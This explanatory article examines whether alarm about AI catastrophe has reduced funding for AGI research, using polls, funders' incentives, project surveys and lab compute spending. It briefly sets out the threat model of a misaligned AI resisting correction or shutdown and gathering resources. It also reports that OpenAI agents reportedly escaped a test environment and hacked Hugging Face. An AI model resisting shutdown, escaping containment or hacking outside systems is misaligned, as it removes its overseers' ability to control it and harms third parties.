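# Has fear of AI risk reduced funding for artificial general intelligence research?

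## What AGI research is, who pays for it and who is alarmed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Companies, governments and private donors have funded attempts to build it since the 2000s, with very little money at first and a great deal now. Over the same period, some researchers, including several who are trying to build AGI, have warned that it could cause a catastrophe or even human extinction. People disagree about how these warnings have affected funding. Some say they deter investors, governments and scientists. Others think they mainly shift money into making AI safe, or that they have attracted money to AGI itself.

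"Alarm" here means both the warnings and the belief behind them. It does not cover every reason to dislike AI. A person may want less money to go to AI because they worry about losing their job, about data centres' electricity use or about a stock-market bubble, without expecting anything worse.

### AGI, narrow AI and safety research

Builders and critics of AGI define it differently. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined it in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI researcher François Chollet has long argued that intelligence is instead how efficiently a system learns skills it has never practised. A system trained on every common office job could meet OpenAI's definition but not Chollet's. Observers can therefore disagree about whether a company is already selling an early AGI or has barely started building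 one.

For most of the field's history, engineers built AI for one task at a time. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. AGI research aims to build a single system that can take on almost any mental task, including ones its makers did not foresee. This research was easy to distinguish from other AI work in 2010, when only a few small groups pursued it. It is harder to distinguish now because the language models that companies sell for customer service or programming are the same ones that the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) regard as steps towards AGI. This means that a law firm paying for a chatbot subscription also indirectly funds AGI research.

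Safety research is work meant to keep AI systems under control or prevent them from causing harm, rather than to make them more capable. It includes testing models for dangerous abilities and studying their inner workings. The boundary is unclear here too. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them worried about these risks, published a method for training an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. The method later helped stop language models from giving abusive or dangerous answers. It also turned clumsy text predictors into assistants that people would pay for, so it is hard to classify the project's funding as either safety or capability spending.

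Some experts fear a catastrophe because of how modern AI is made. Engineers train a system by rewarding some behaviour over other behaviour, rather than writing out its goals, and the result may pursue something they did not intend. A system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist being corrected or switched off, since either could stop it from reaching that goal. It would also have reason to gather money, computers or influence, which help with nearly any goal. If it were much more capable than people, they might be unable to stop it. Other experts worry more about people using advanced AI to make a biological weapon or seize power, and about competition that leaves the labs little time for testing. Many researchers find some or all of these dangers far-fetched.

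### The four kinds of funder

Private investors buy shares in AI companies and want to sell them later for more. They include venture capital firms, which back young companies, and the investment funds of wealthy states. They can invest without believing in AGI if they expect a lab's products to sell or the next buyer to pay a higher price. An investor who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe may refuse to invest on principle, or may invest anyway, reasoning that the lab will go ahead without that money.

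Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta can pay for research and data centres out of their own revenue from advertising, software and cloud computing, so they need to persuade fewer outsiders first. They want to create new products and to stop a rival's AI from taking their existing business. Microsoft also holds a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic.

Governments pay for university research, public computing centres and military projects because they want knowledge, economic growth and an advantage over other countries. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump expressing the last motive in September 2026: "whoever wins AI, wins." Elected governments also answer to voters, who may disagree.

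Philanthropists, meaning rich individuals and the foundations that give their money away, expect no financial return. They want to fund what they consider a public benefit, and several of the donors most active in AI want to lower the risk of catastrophe. Alarm that might make an investor hesitate can therefore be a donor's whole reason for giving. But philanthropists have not funded only safety research. OpenAI, for example, began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations.

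### Four waves of alarm

Around 2010 the debate was small and mostly online. Much of it involved the blog LessWrong and the Singularity Institute, a Californian nonprofit that expected an AI with badly chosen goals to be lethal. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel disputed this view in a 2010 essay.

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book arguing for concern about AI, and the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave similar warnings to a mass audience. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released an open letter that asked for research on keeping AI beneficial, and thousands of people signed it.

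In March 2023 the same institute published a much sharper letter that called on labs to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months. That May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

The warnings of September 2026 came from inside the AI labs. After a researcher left Anthropic saying that the people building AI think it could kill everyone, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the leading American AI companies to slow down together. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

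Explanations for why this wave spread further than earlier ones are partly guesswork. In *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, Garfinkle (2026) reports a colleague's view that people had a concrete case to picture because OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The colleague also mentioned growing unease about data centres and jobs, so the response to a warning about extinction may have partly reflected other worries.

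These dates are useful for comparison with funding, but the comparison is hard to interpret because warnings and investment both tend to come just after AI has improved. The 2023 letter appeared four months after the launch of ChatGPT, which investors had also noticed.

### What the public fears

Few of the people who answer opinion polls control any money for AGI research, but they can influence the politicians who write budgets and laws. Many of them are now alarmed in the strict sense. Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* on 13–15 September 2026, starting the day after news of Amodei's appeal. It asked how great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% answered "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and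 26% called it moderate. Landymore adds that 22% thought it very small or nil. About half believed that AI leaders who issue such warnings are sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported a still higher figure two weeks later, with 38% of Americans very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Concern is a looser measure than estimated risk, because someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may still be concerned about it given the stakes. When the same pollsters asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Both could be catastrophes, but the second is nearer to what the resigning researcher and the early writers on LessWrong had in mind. CBS News' *Will AI harm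 humans?* found that most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

The figures newspapers quote most often come from a different sort of question, about the pace of AI development. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, presents a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (AP-NORC), which drew its sample at random from a standing national panel. In the poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The share who answered "too fast" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Hendrix compared this result with four other national polls from 2026. Across the five polls, between 55% and 77% of respondents wanted a slower pace or thought the current one was too fast.

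| Pollster and dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should US companies stop developing powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", slow down until then, keep the current pace or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| *The Economist* and YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% too quickly |
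| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the country "developing too fast, not developing fast enough", or moving at about the right pace? | 64% too fast |
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News and YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about "the speed of A.I. research and development": stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 12% stop, 43% slow down |

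All five questions measure opinions about the pace of AI, not fear of catastrophe. Differences in wording probably explain much of the spread. Quinnipiac gave people untested safety as a reason to stop or slow down, and 77% chose one or the other. CBS News gave no reason and got 55% about a week earlier. Fox News asked about the *use* of AI, which could mean chatbots in schools as easily as research in a lab. Its poll is useful mainly because it shows that a clear majority already thought AI was moving too quickly in January, before the summer's hacking incident and well before the September warnings.

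People who think AI is moving too fast may have ordinary reasons, such as fear of losing their jobs. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press for Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), mentioned the killer robots of the *Terminator* films but said his first concern was the loss of jobs, including his own.

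The best data on how alarm itself has changed over time comes from YouGov, which has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, weeks after the letter calling for a pause, YouGov found 19% of 20,810 adults very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, though at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people. By the end of 2024 the total had dropped from 46% to 36%, according to the trade site MarketingProfs, which also reported a figure of 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. Concern was rising again by mid-2025. YouGov noted that over the same months fewer people came to expect AI to cut jobs in their own industry. Fear of extinction and fear for jobs can therefore move in opposite directions, which makes a poll about one a poor measure of the other.

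YouGov's most recent comparison, *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, found that 61% of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity in September 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If that is right, alarm has grown mainly among people with little influence over a Republican administration's budget. This is hard to reconcile with the *Politico* poll, in which 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The polls worded their questions differently, and Public First was polling at the height of the news, so conservatives' concern may have been changing or the figure may depend on the wording.

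Other surveys have found broader unease about AI. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The latest figure is from June 2026, so it doesn't cover the autumn. Gallup found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. In Britain, 41% of people told King's College London in April 2026 that they were afraid of AI, but they didn't have to say why. When YouGov asked Americans in March 2026 about technology in general, 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race, but 84% were concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy.

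Despite public fear that AI could cause human extinction, only 12% of respondents told CBS News that companies should stop developing it altogether. In the *Politico* poll, 48% said that AI was already good enough and that development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue for the sake of the benefits. Safety rules have much more support. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% would not.

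## The claim that alarm drives funding away

Some people who want AI to advance think that warnings of catastrophe lead funders to withhold money from AGI research. "Deterrence" here means money or labour that people withhold from AGI research because of alarm. Robert Atkinson, the head of a Washington think tank, predicted deterrence in 2015, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said in 2026 that it was happening. Ben Goertzel's 2010 essay against the Singularity Institute made a similar but slightly different complaint.

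### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Goertzel was building an open-source AGI project called OpenCog when people influenced by the Singularity Institute began posting many comments on his blog. Some hoped OpenCog would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody. He replied with an essay, which is on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). In it, he used the term "Scary Idea" for the belief that building an advanced AGI without first proving it harmless would very probably end the human race.

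Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity but had seen no good argument that it was likely to. He tried to reconstruct one from the institute's writings. In his reconstruction, a mind picked at random would probably not care about people, and human values are so fragile that a rough copy of them would not be good enough. An AGI would improve itself too quickly for anyone to stop it, and the result would be fatal unless its makers had proved the design safe. Goertzel found the point about random minds reasonably plausible and doubted the rest.

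Goertzel did not claim in the essay that alarm drives funders away. He mentioned money mainly when describing his own dealings with the institute, which helped his company Novamente pay for the start of OpenCog in 2008. That relationship weakened after the institute changed leaders, and the institute later decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. In a separate passage, he wrote that anyone who fully accepted the Scary Idea should neither work on practical AGI projects nor publish theory on how to build AGI, and that the institute's own researchers were avoiding practical AGI work for this reason. He did not connect the two passages or say that fear lost OpenCog the institute's support, and he stayed on as an adviser to the institute.

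He said that the idea would be harmful if more people believed it, and he thought that holding back AGI would lead to deaths from disease that it could prevent. But he also wrote that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress, whatever he or the critics of technology did, so he had little reason to expect funding to run out.

### The Luddite Award

Atkinson founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which promotes policies to speed up innovation. ITIF used to give a mock prize called the Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed mechanised looms in the early nineteenth century. ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees on 21 December 2015. They included the governor of California, for vetoing radio tags in driving licences, and "alarmists" such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, for warning of an AI apocalypse.

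The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015) quotes Atkinson as arguing that doomsday scenarios made it harder for the public, policymakers and scientists to support more funding. He said that if the campaign continued, it "could potentially dry up funding for AI research", except for money to control AI rather than enable it. He asked what legislator would want to be known as "the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race". He also thought the fear was premature. Gizmodo Australia quotes him as saying that fully autonomous AI, if it ever came, was "more like a century than a decade" away.

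Because Atkinson made an exception for control, he was predicting some diversion of money from AGI research to safety work as well as some overall cuts. If alarm leads a government to move a grant from building AI to controlling it, total spending on AI stays the same. A test that looked only at total AI budgets could therefore miss the diversion.

The alarmists won, with 27% of a public vote. When ITIF announced the result, it extended the prediction to private money, arguing that needless panic could discourage "more robust public and private investment". Atkinson added that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite and that it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in advancing AI research. He called this ironic. Musk's investment is also a problem for Atkinson's argument, since alarm about AI evidently did not deter one of the loudest alarmists from funding it.

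By June 2016 Atkinson was putting less weight on research budgets. *“It’s Going to Kill Us!” and Other Myths* (Atkinson, 2016) warned that policymakers might try to slow AI down, which they can do through regulation without cutting grants. It listed extermination as the last of five myths, after the fears that AI would destroy most jobs, make people stupid, end privacy and enable bias. If a politician had cut a budget that year, any of these fears might have been the reason. Atkinson also asked governments for much more research money, some of it to make AI safer, so he was not against safety research as such. His warning was a forecast, and neither his executive summary nor the award announcement names a grant or a budget that alarm had already reduced.

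### Huang's complaint

A decade later Huang claimed that alarm was already driving investment away. On a podcast in January 2026 he complained that 90% of the messaging about AI concerned the end of the world and pessimism. According to TechSpot, he added that "we're scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer", more productive and more useful. He didn't identify these people or estimate how much they had held back. Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026) quotes a Business Insider report that Nvidia declined to elaborate. Huang also argued on the podcast that the AI bubble was a myth.

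Nvidia sells the chips that run much of the AI industry, so Huang has an obvious interest in more investment. He is also well placed to notice if customers become too worried to invest. His interest alone is not a reason to dismiss the remark, but he gave no evidence that anyone could check.

Huang and Atkinson also disagreed about safety funding. Atkinson expected money for controlling AI to continue despite the panic, while Huang counted investment in safer AI among the losses, perhaps because Atkinson was thinking about legislators and Huang presumably about companies and investors.

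Huang criticised doom talk several more times in 2026, but on these occasions he objected to bad science and needless fear. In March, asked about Anthropic's contract negotiations with the Pentagon, he said "Warning is good, scaring is less good" (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering*, 2026). In May he said that predictions of an AI apocalypse would backfire, which Ma (2026) reported alongside his objections to the idea that AI will wipe out much of the workforce. In September he called the doomsday predictions "irresponsible" and put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at 0% (Hong, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, 2026). He also found them "hurtful" (Scribner, *Enough predictions*, 2026).

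One of Huang's September remarks even suggests the opposite. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that he told a Goldman Sachs conference there was so much talk about cybersecurity because the industry "is getting ready to launch some products". If he was right, fear of AI was helping companies sell products.

### What has to be true

Neither Atkinson nor Huang explained step by step how a warning leads to a smaller budget. Their claim depends on four premises:

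1. Alarm reaches the people who control money for AGI research.
2. Those people believe it, or fear that others will blame them for ignoring it.
3. They withhold money for that reason and not for another.
4. Nobody else fills the gap.

The effect of alarm on funding can shrink at each step. Suppose that funders would have spent $100 million on AGI research without any alarm, and that the warnings reach funders who hold $80 million of it. If a quarter of that $80 million belongs to funders who believe the warnings or fear blame, and they withhold half of their share, AGI research initially loses $10 million. If other funders then replace half of that, the net loss is $5 million. These numbers are invented, but they show how widespread alarm could lead to only a small loss. Any money that alarm brings into AGI research, called attraction here, would reduce the net loss further or turn it into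 a gain.

In 2010, alarm about AI hardly reached funders. Goertzel was glad that the Scary Idea had not spread beyond a small part of the futurist community. By September 2026, Garfinkle was writing about the warnings in *Fortune*'s newsletter on business deals, so investors can hardly have missed them. A better objection today to the claim that alarm drives funding away is that investors have heard the warnings but keep them out of their work. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the credit-rating firm S&P, whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. Sarma said no, and that the question didn't necessarily come up in meetings. But investors who never discuss extinction may still discuss what frightened voters or governments will do, and alarm can affect their funding decisions that way.

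Many investors seem not to believe warnings that AI could end humanity, or at least not to act on them. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, a financial firm, told Peck that he was far less worried about AI ending humanity than about operational and security failures, such as the faulty software update that wiped out a good part of the market value of CrowdStrike, a security company. Even an investor who believes the warnings has a reason to ignore them when choosing shares, because selling wouldn't protect anyone if AI killed everyone.

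Atkinson's point about legislators is the best reply, because a politician who thinks the risk is tiny may still not want to have voted for the money. Fear of catastrophe can also affect investors who don't believe in it, if they expect other people to react to it. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told Peck that some investors worry that talk of doom will prompt the White House to take a stake in Anthropic and dilute theirs. Politics can move share prices. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) describes a sell-off in November, though the voters who set it off were angry about data centres.

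Alarm's effect on scientists is less clear. Atkinson expected it to weaken their support for funding too, and many do take the danger seriously. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at AI conferences. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. They had evidently continued doing AI research anyway, though the survey would have missed anyone who had already quit the field out of fear.

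A funder who takes the danger seriously may decide to spend more. Mandeep Singh, who heads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, thinks existential risk counts in the AI companies' favour, if anything. As Peck explains the reasoning, companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI, so the spending would no longer be optional. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, likewise suggests that extinction warnings may advertise the technology's power.

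Alexander rejects the suspicion that AI companies invented the warnings to raise their share prices, pointing out that Dario Amodei was already discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is good evidence that Amodei is sincere, but it doesn't show how the warnings affect funding, because a sincere warning can impress a buyer as much as a cynical one.

A defender of the deterrence claim could answer that funders react differently to alarm. It might lead a defence ministry to buy more AI and a church's pension fund to refuse to own any. That is plausible, but the claim then depends on which reaction is larger, and stories about individual investors can't settle that. Investors' stated reasons are also unreliable. An investor who doubts that a lab will ever make a profit might cite the risk to humanity instead, while one who privately fears AI might cite doubts about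 profit because that is less embarrassing.

If one venture capital firm turns down a frontier lab on principle, another can buy the shares. For companies that many investors want to own, this is the strongest objection to the claim that alarm drives funding away. On a much smaller scale, Goertzel says his OpenCog project was moving forward with other people's help after the Singularity Institute had lost interest.

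When a funder withdraws, however, others don't always replace all of the money. The next investor may demand a lower share price or more control. A small field may have only one or two possible backers, and companies have little reason to replace a government grant for research whose results they could not sell. It is therefore more plausible that alarm reduced funding for a university group in 2010 than for a frontier lab in 2026, although there was much less alarm in 2010.

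### Russell and Tegmark's reply

Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark replied to ITIF three days after it announced the nominees. Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, and Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and the president of the Future of Life Institute. In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, Russell and Tegmark (2015) said they aimed to keep AI research going by keeping it beneficial, not to slow it down. They called Atkinson's worry about funding unfounded. As the debate intensified over the previous two years, AI had attracted more investment than ever, including the billion dollars announced for OpenAI, which Musk and others had founded weeks earlier.

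The record investment total mainly shows that if the warnings had scared off some funders by the end of 2015, others had more than made up for them. Russell and Tegmark offered no evidence about whether legislators or investors had heard the warnings, believed them or acted on them. The total also doesn't rule out an effect, because investment might have grown even faster without the warnings, and nobody can observe what it would have been. Most AI in 2015 was narrow, so funding for AGI research could have fallen while the total grew. Private investment is also weak evidence about Atkinson's legislators, who were spending public money.

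OpenAI is better evidence against Atkinson's claim than the total is, because it was an attempt to build advanced AI and was partly funded by one of the people ITIF had just nominated for scaring funders away. Russell and Tegmark also mentioned $10 million from Musk and $15 million from the Leverhulme Foundation for research on keeping AI beneficial, but those gifts don't contradict Atkinson, who had expected funding for research on controlling AI to continue.

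They also wrote that biologists and chemists had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons, and that both sciences had flourished. The comparison works well for the proposed ban on autonomous weapons, which ITIF had also nominated for the award, but less well for AGI. A weapons ban rules out one use of a science, whereas people alarmed about AGI fear what the research is meant to produce.

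Russell and Tegmark also warned that neglecting safety could slow AI research if systems went out of control and shook public confidence. They compared this to the "Flash Crash" on the stock market. Like Atkinson, they thought a frightened public could hold the field back, but they worried about fear caused by accidents rather than by warnings.

The sharpest criticism of Atkinson was that he seemed to want researchers to hide possible dangers rather than risk losing money. This criticism is about what researchers should do, and it would be just as strong if he were right that alarm drives funding away.

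### Opponents of AGI who hope it is true

Some people who want AGI research to slow down also expect alarm to drive funding away, and they welcome it. According to one 2023 argument, if enough of the public came to see AI research as evil and were disgusted by it, investors who already avoid tobacco, weapons or gambling would avoid AI too. The stigma would spread by association, until a company like Microsoft or Google had to close or sell its AGI work to protect its share price. Suppliers would stop dealing with the labs, talented people would choose less shameful careers, and strict laws would become easier to pass. At least some people who find this likely hope it would pause the research for decades without violence.

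This account is more detailed than ITIF's, and it explains how public feeling might affect a company that doesn't need outside money. But fear of extinction is only one thing that could provoke that feeling. Job losses, AI-made pornography and violent crimes might provoke it sooner, and funding lost to that sort of anger would not count as deterrence. Tobacco and weapons companies still find investors, so stigma may make it more expensive for AI companies to raise money without preventing them from doing so.

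Remmelt (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, hoped a crash would help efforts to restrict AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing more than $5 billion a year at the time, and Remmelt thought a crash would leave them "funding-deprived" and too distracted to resist those efforts. Remmelt expected public outrage to follow, over the wasted money as well as the harm. In this scenario, the labs lose funding because of their bad finances, and the anger comes afterwards. Someone who later saw low investment and high public hostility in the same year could easily think the hostility came first.

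The agreement between ITIF and the campaigners opposing it is weak evidence, because both were predicting something they had not yet seen and both had a reason to think alarm is powerful. ITIF wanted people to stop spreading alarm, and the campaigners wanted it to work.

### What each funder should do if the claim is right

If alarm drives funding away, we should expect private investors to react first. After a prominent warning that arrives without other important news, shares in the companies that depend most on AGI would fall compared with those of other technology companies. Frontier labs would raise less money than their sales and progress suggest, or accept worse terms. Some of the investors who turn them down would mention catastrophe where they have no obvious reason to make it up, such as in private records that later become public.

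Any effect on the big technology companies should be weaker and slower, because they depend less on outside money. Managers alarmed by AI risk would cut the training of the most capable models first and keep spending on ordinary products. If they cut both at once, disappointing profits would be a more likely explanation than alarm.

If Atkinson's argument about blame is right, we would expect legislators to refuse or reduce money for building AGI and give the danger as a reason, without cutting money for controlling it. We would expect this most where their own voters are most alarmed. A cut that falls equally on AI, astronomy and cancer research would suggest a tight budget rather than fear of AI.

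Philanthropists who accept the warnings can be expected to stop funding work that makes AI more capable. They may well fund safety research instead, but this reduces AGI funding only if the money would otherwise have gone to AGI rather than, for example, malaria nets. If Huang is right that fear also keeps people from investing in safer AI, funding for safety should be shrinking too.

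## What counts as funding for AGI research, and as a reduction

Whether fear of AI risk has reduced funding for AGI research depends on what we count. The narrowest measure is the number of projects whose stated goal is AGI. A broader one is what frontier labs spend on research and computing, and the broadest is all investment in AI. These measures can move in opposite directions. If a few university groups give up on AGI in the year that Google doubles its spending on data centres, the number of AGI projects falls while total AI investment rises.

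### Projects that say they are building AGI

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, published attempts in 2017 and 2020 to list every active AGI project in the world. The first, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), drew on earlier technical surveys, the field's journal and conference proceedings, two online lists and Google searches. It lists 45 projects in 30 countries, most of them at companies or universities. The three largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European academic effort to simulate the brain.

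*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) listed 72 projects in 37 countries. That was 60% more projects than were listed in 2017, but most of the increase came from better searching. The new search added Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, GitHub, where programmers share code, and suggestions from readers. It found 25 projects that had already existed in 2017, which raised the count for that year to 70. Thirteen of those 70 appeared inactive by 2020, and 15 new ones had started. The 2020 count may still be slightly low by comparison, because six of the projects added to the 2017 count had not been publicly visible at the time, and about as many may have been hidden in 2020.

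Private companies hosted 39 of the projects listed for 2020, at least in part, up from 32 in the corrected list for 2017. Universities hosted 15, down from 21. Governments hosted only three but funded more. The European Union funded the Human Brain Project, and American military agencies such as DARPA funded several university groups, mainly for basic research. Fitzgerald and colleagues saw no sign in public records that any government was pursuing AGI for strategic advantage.

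The number of university projects fell from 21 to 15 after the warnings of 2014 and 2015. The timing could suggest deterrence, but the paper attributes the drop mainly to project leaders leaving. One had retired, and others had moved to different AI projects or jobs. Because the paper relied on published information, it would probably have missed a leader who moved on out of fear or after a funder had quietly lost interest, but nothing in its findings suggests either.

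A list of projects doesn't measure how much money they receive. The largest projects in 2020 had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest, but DeepMind and a hobbyist's GitHub page each added one to the total. A project also counted as active if it had posted any update in the previous three years, so one that disbanded in 2019 could still count as active in 2020. A sudden loss of funding would therefore take years to show in the count.

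The list also left out deep learning projects unless their makers said they were trying to build AGI, because deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, was already so common. The 2020 list has no entry for Google Brain, whose researchers had helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Counting declared projects therefore makes the most sense for the small field of around 2010.

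### What frontier labs spend

A better measure for the 2020s is how much the frontier labs spend on research. Most of that money goes on computing power, or "compute", which labs also use to run finished models for customers (inference). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. Epoch thinks a larger share went to research in 2024.

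Research spending can grow even as its share of a company's compute falls. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and projected about $9 billion for 2025. Research's share of the company's compute fell over that period because the cost of serving customers grew even faster.

Estimates for individual companies vary a lot. The OpenAI figures below come from press reports that Epoch AI collected. The others come from Voronoi's graphic *The Costs of AI Companies*, which also covers the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

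| Company | Compute for research and training | Compute for serving users | Research share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4 billion | $1.8 billion | 69% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | $0.14 billion | $0.04 billion | about 78% |
| Z.ai | $0.18 billion | $0.01 billion | about 95% |

These numbers are less certain than they look. OpenAI's $4 billion includes $1 billion of research compute whose cost the company spread over several years, which may be why the total is lower than Epoch AI's other figure for 2024. The Anthropic estimate is based on company projections that were made before the year ended and that Epoch AI describes as "optimistic".

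Research compute leaves out researchers' salaries, which Epoch could not separate from Anthropic's other costs. It also wrongly includes some safety research and some work that has little to do with AGI, such as making a model cheaper to run. Counting only the training of released models would be worse, since Epoch estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

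Company-wide spending totals are easier to find, but they are harder to use because they include more than research. Josh You (2026) reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. That total alone doesn't show how much was for research. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's operating expenses for the quarter were $17.5 billion, including about $2 billion in charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations to charity. Nolan also reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion over the coming years, mostly on compute and infrastructure.

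The money a lab raises also differs from the money it spends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it on hand. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion. If investors became frightened, fundraising could collapse long before research did.

### All investment in AI

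Newspapers most often quote figures for all AI investment, including data-centre spending, which is approaching $1 trillion a year. Much of this investment has little to do with AGI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta probably used less than half. If all five split their compute between research and other uses as evenly as OpenAI did, their research used less than a quarter of the world's total. The rest served their customers, ran the systems that choose posts for Instagram, or went to smaller AI developers and to work on images, biology and robots.

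Adding up investment can also count the same chips more than once. xAI, now part of SpaceX, built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, then agreed to rent all of it and part of a second data centre to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Adding together the cost of building Colossus, Anthropic's rent and the investors' money that pays the rent would count one set of chips three times. Totals for private investment also leave out public grants and donations, including the government research money that Atkinson was worried about.

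Total investment is also too large for a moderate amount of deterrence to show up in it. If OpenAI had cut its research compute by a fifth at the end of 2025, the world's AI compute would have been 1% to 1.5% smaller, in a year when it roughly tripled.

### Hard cases

Anthropic is the hardest company to classify. Its share prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity", but Anthropic also trains some of the most capable models in the world. Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and complains that the prospectus mentions the danger to human existence only briefly.

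The sensible rule is to classify money by what it pays for and to treat the funder's motive as a separate question. Training a frontier model is AGI research, whoever does it, and studying how to control the model is safety research. If fear of AI risk brought in the money, the training counts as attraction. Counting everything Anthropic spends as safety research would misclassify as diversion billions of dollars spent on building more capable AI. The same rule applies to the start-up Safe Superintelligence. Safety researchers may need powerful models to study, which would make some of the training a cost of safety, but that training still makes AI more capable.

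A donor who fears a catastrophe may also give a lab money in return for a say in how it is run, as one did with OpenAI in 2017. Even if the donor wants only influence, a grant that the lab can spend as it likes is AGI funding given out of fear of AI risk. Restricting the grant to safety work doesn't necessarily change this. If the lab had already planned to spend $10 million on safety, a restricted gift of $10 million lets it move its own $10 million to something else. The donor might later use the influence to slow the lab down, which would be a real reduction but should be counted in the year it happens.

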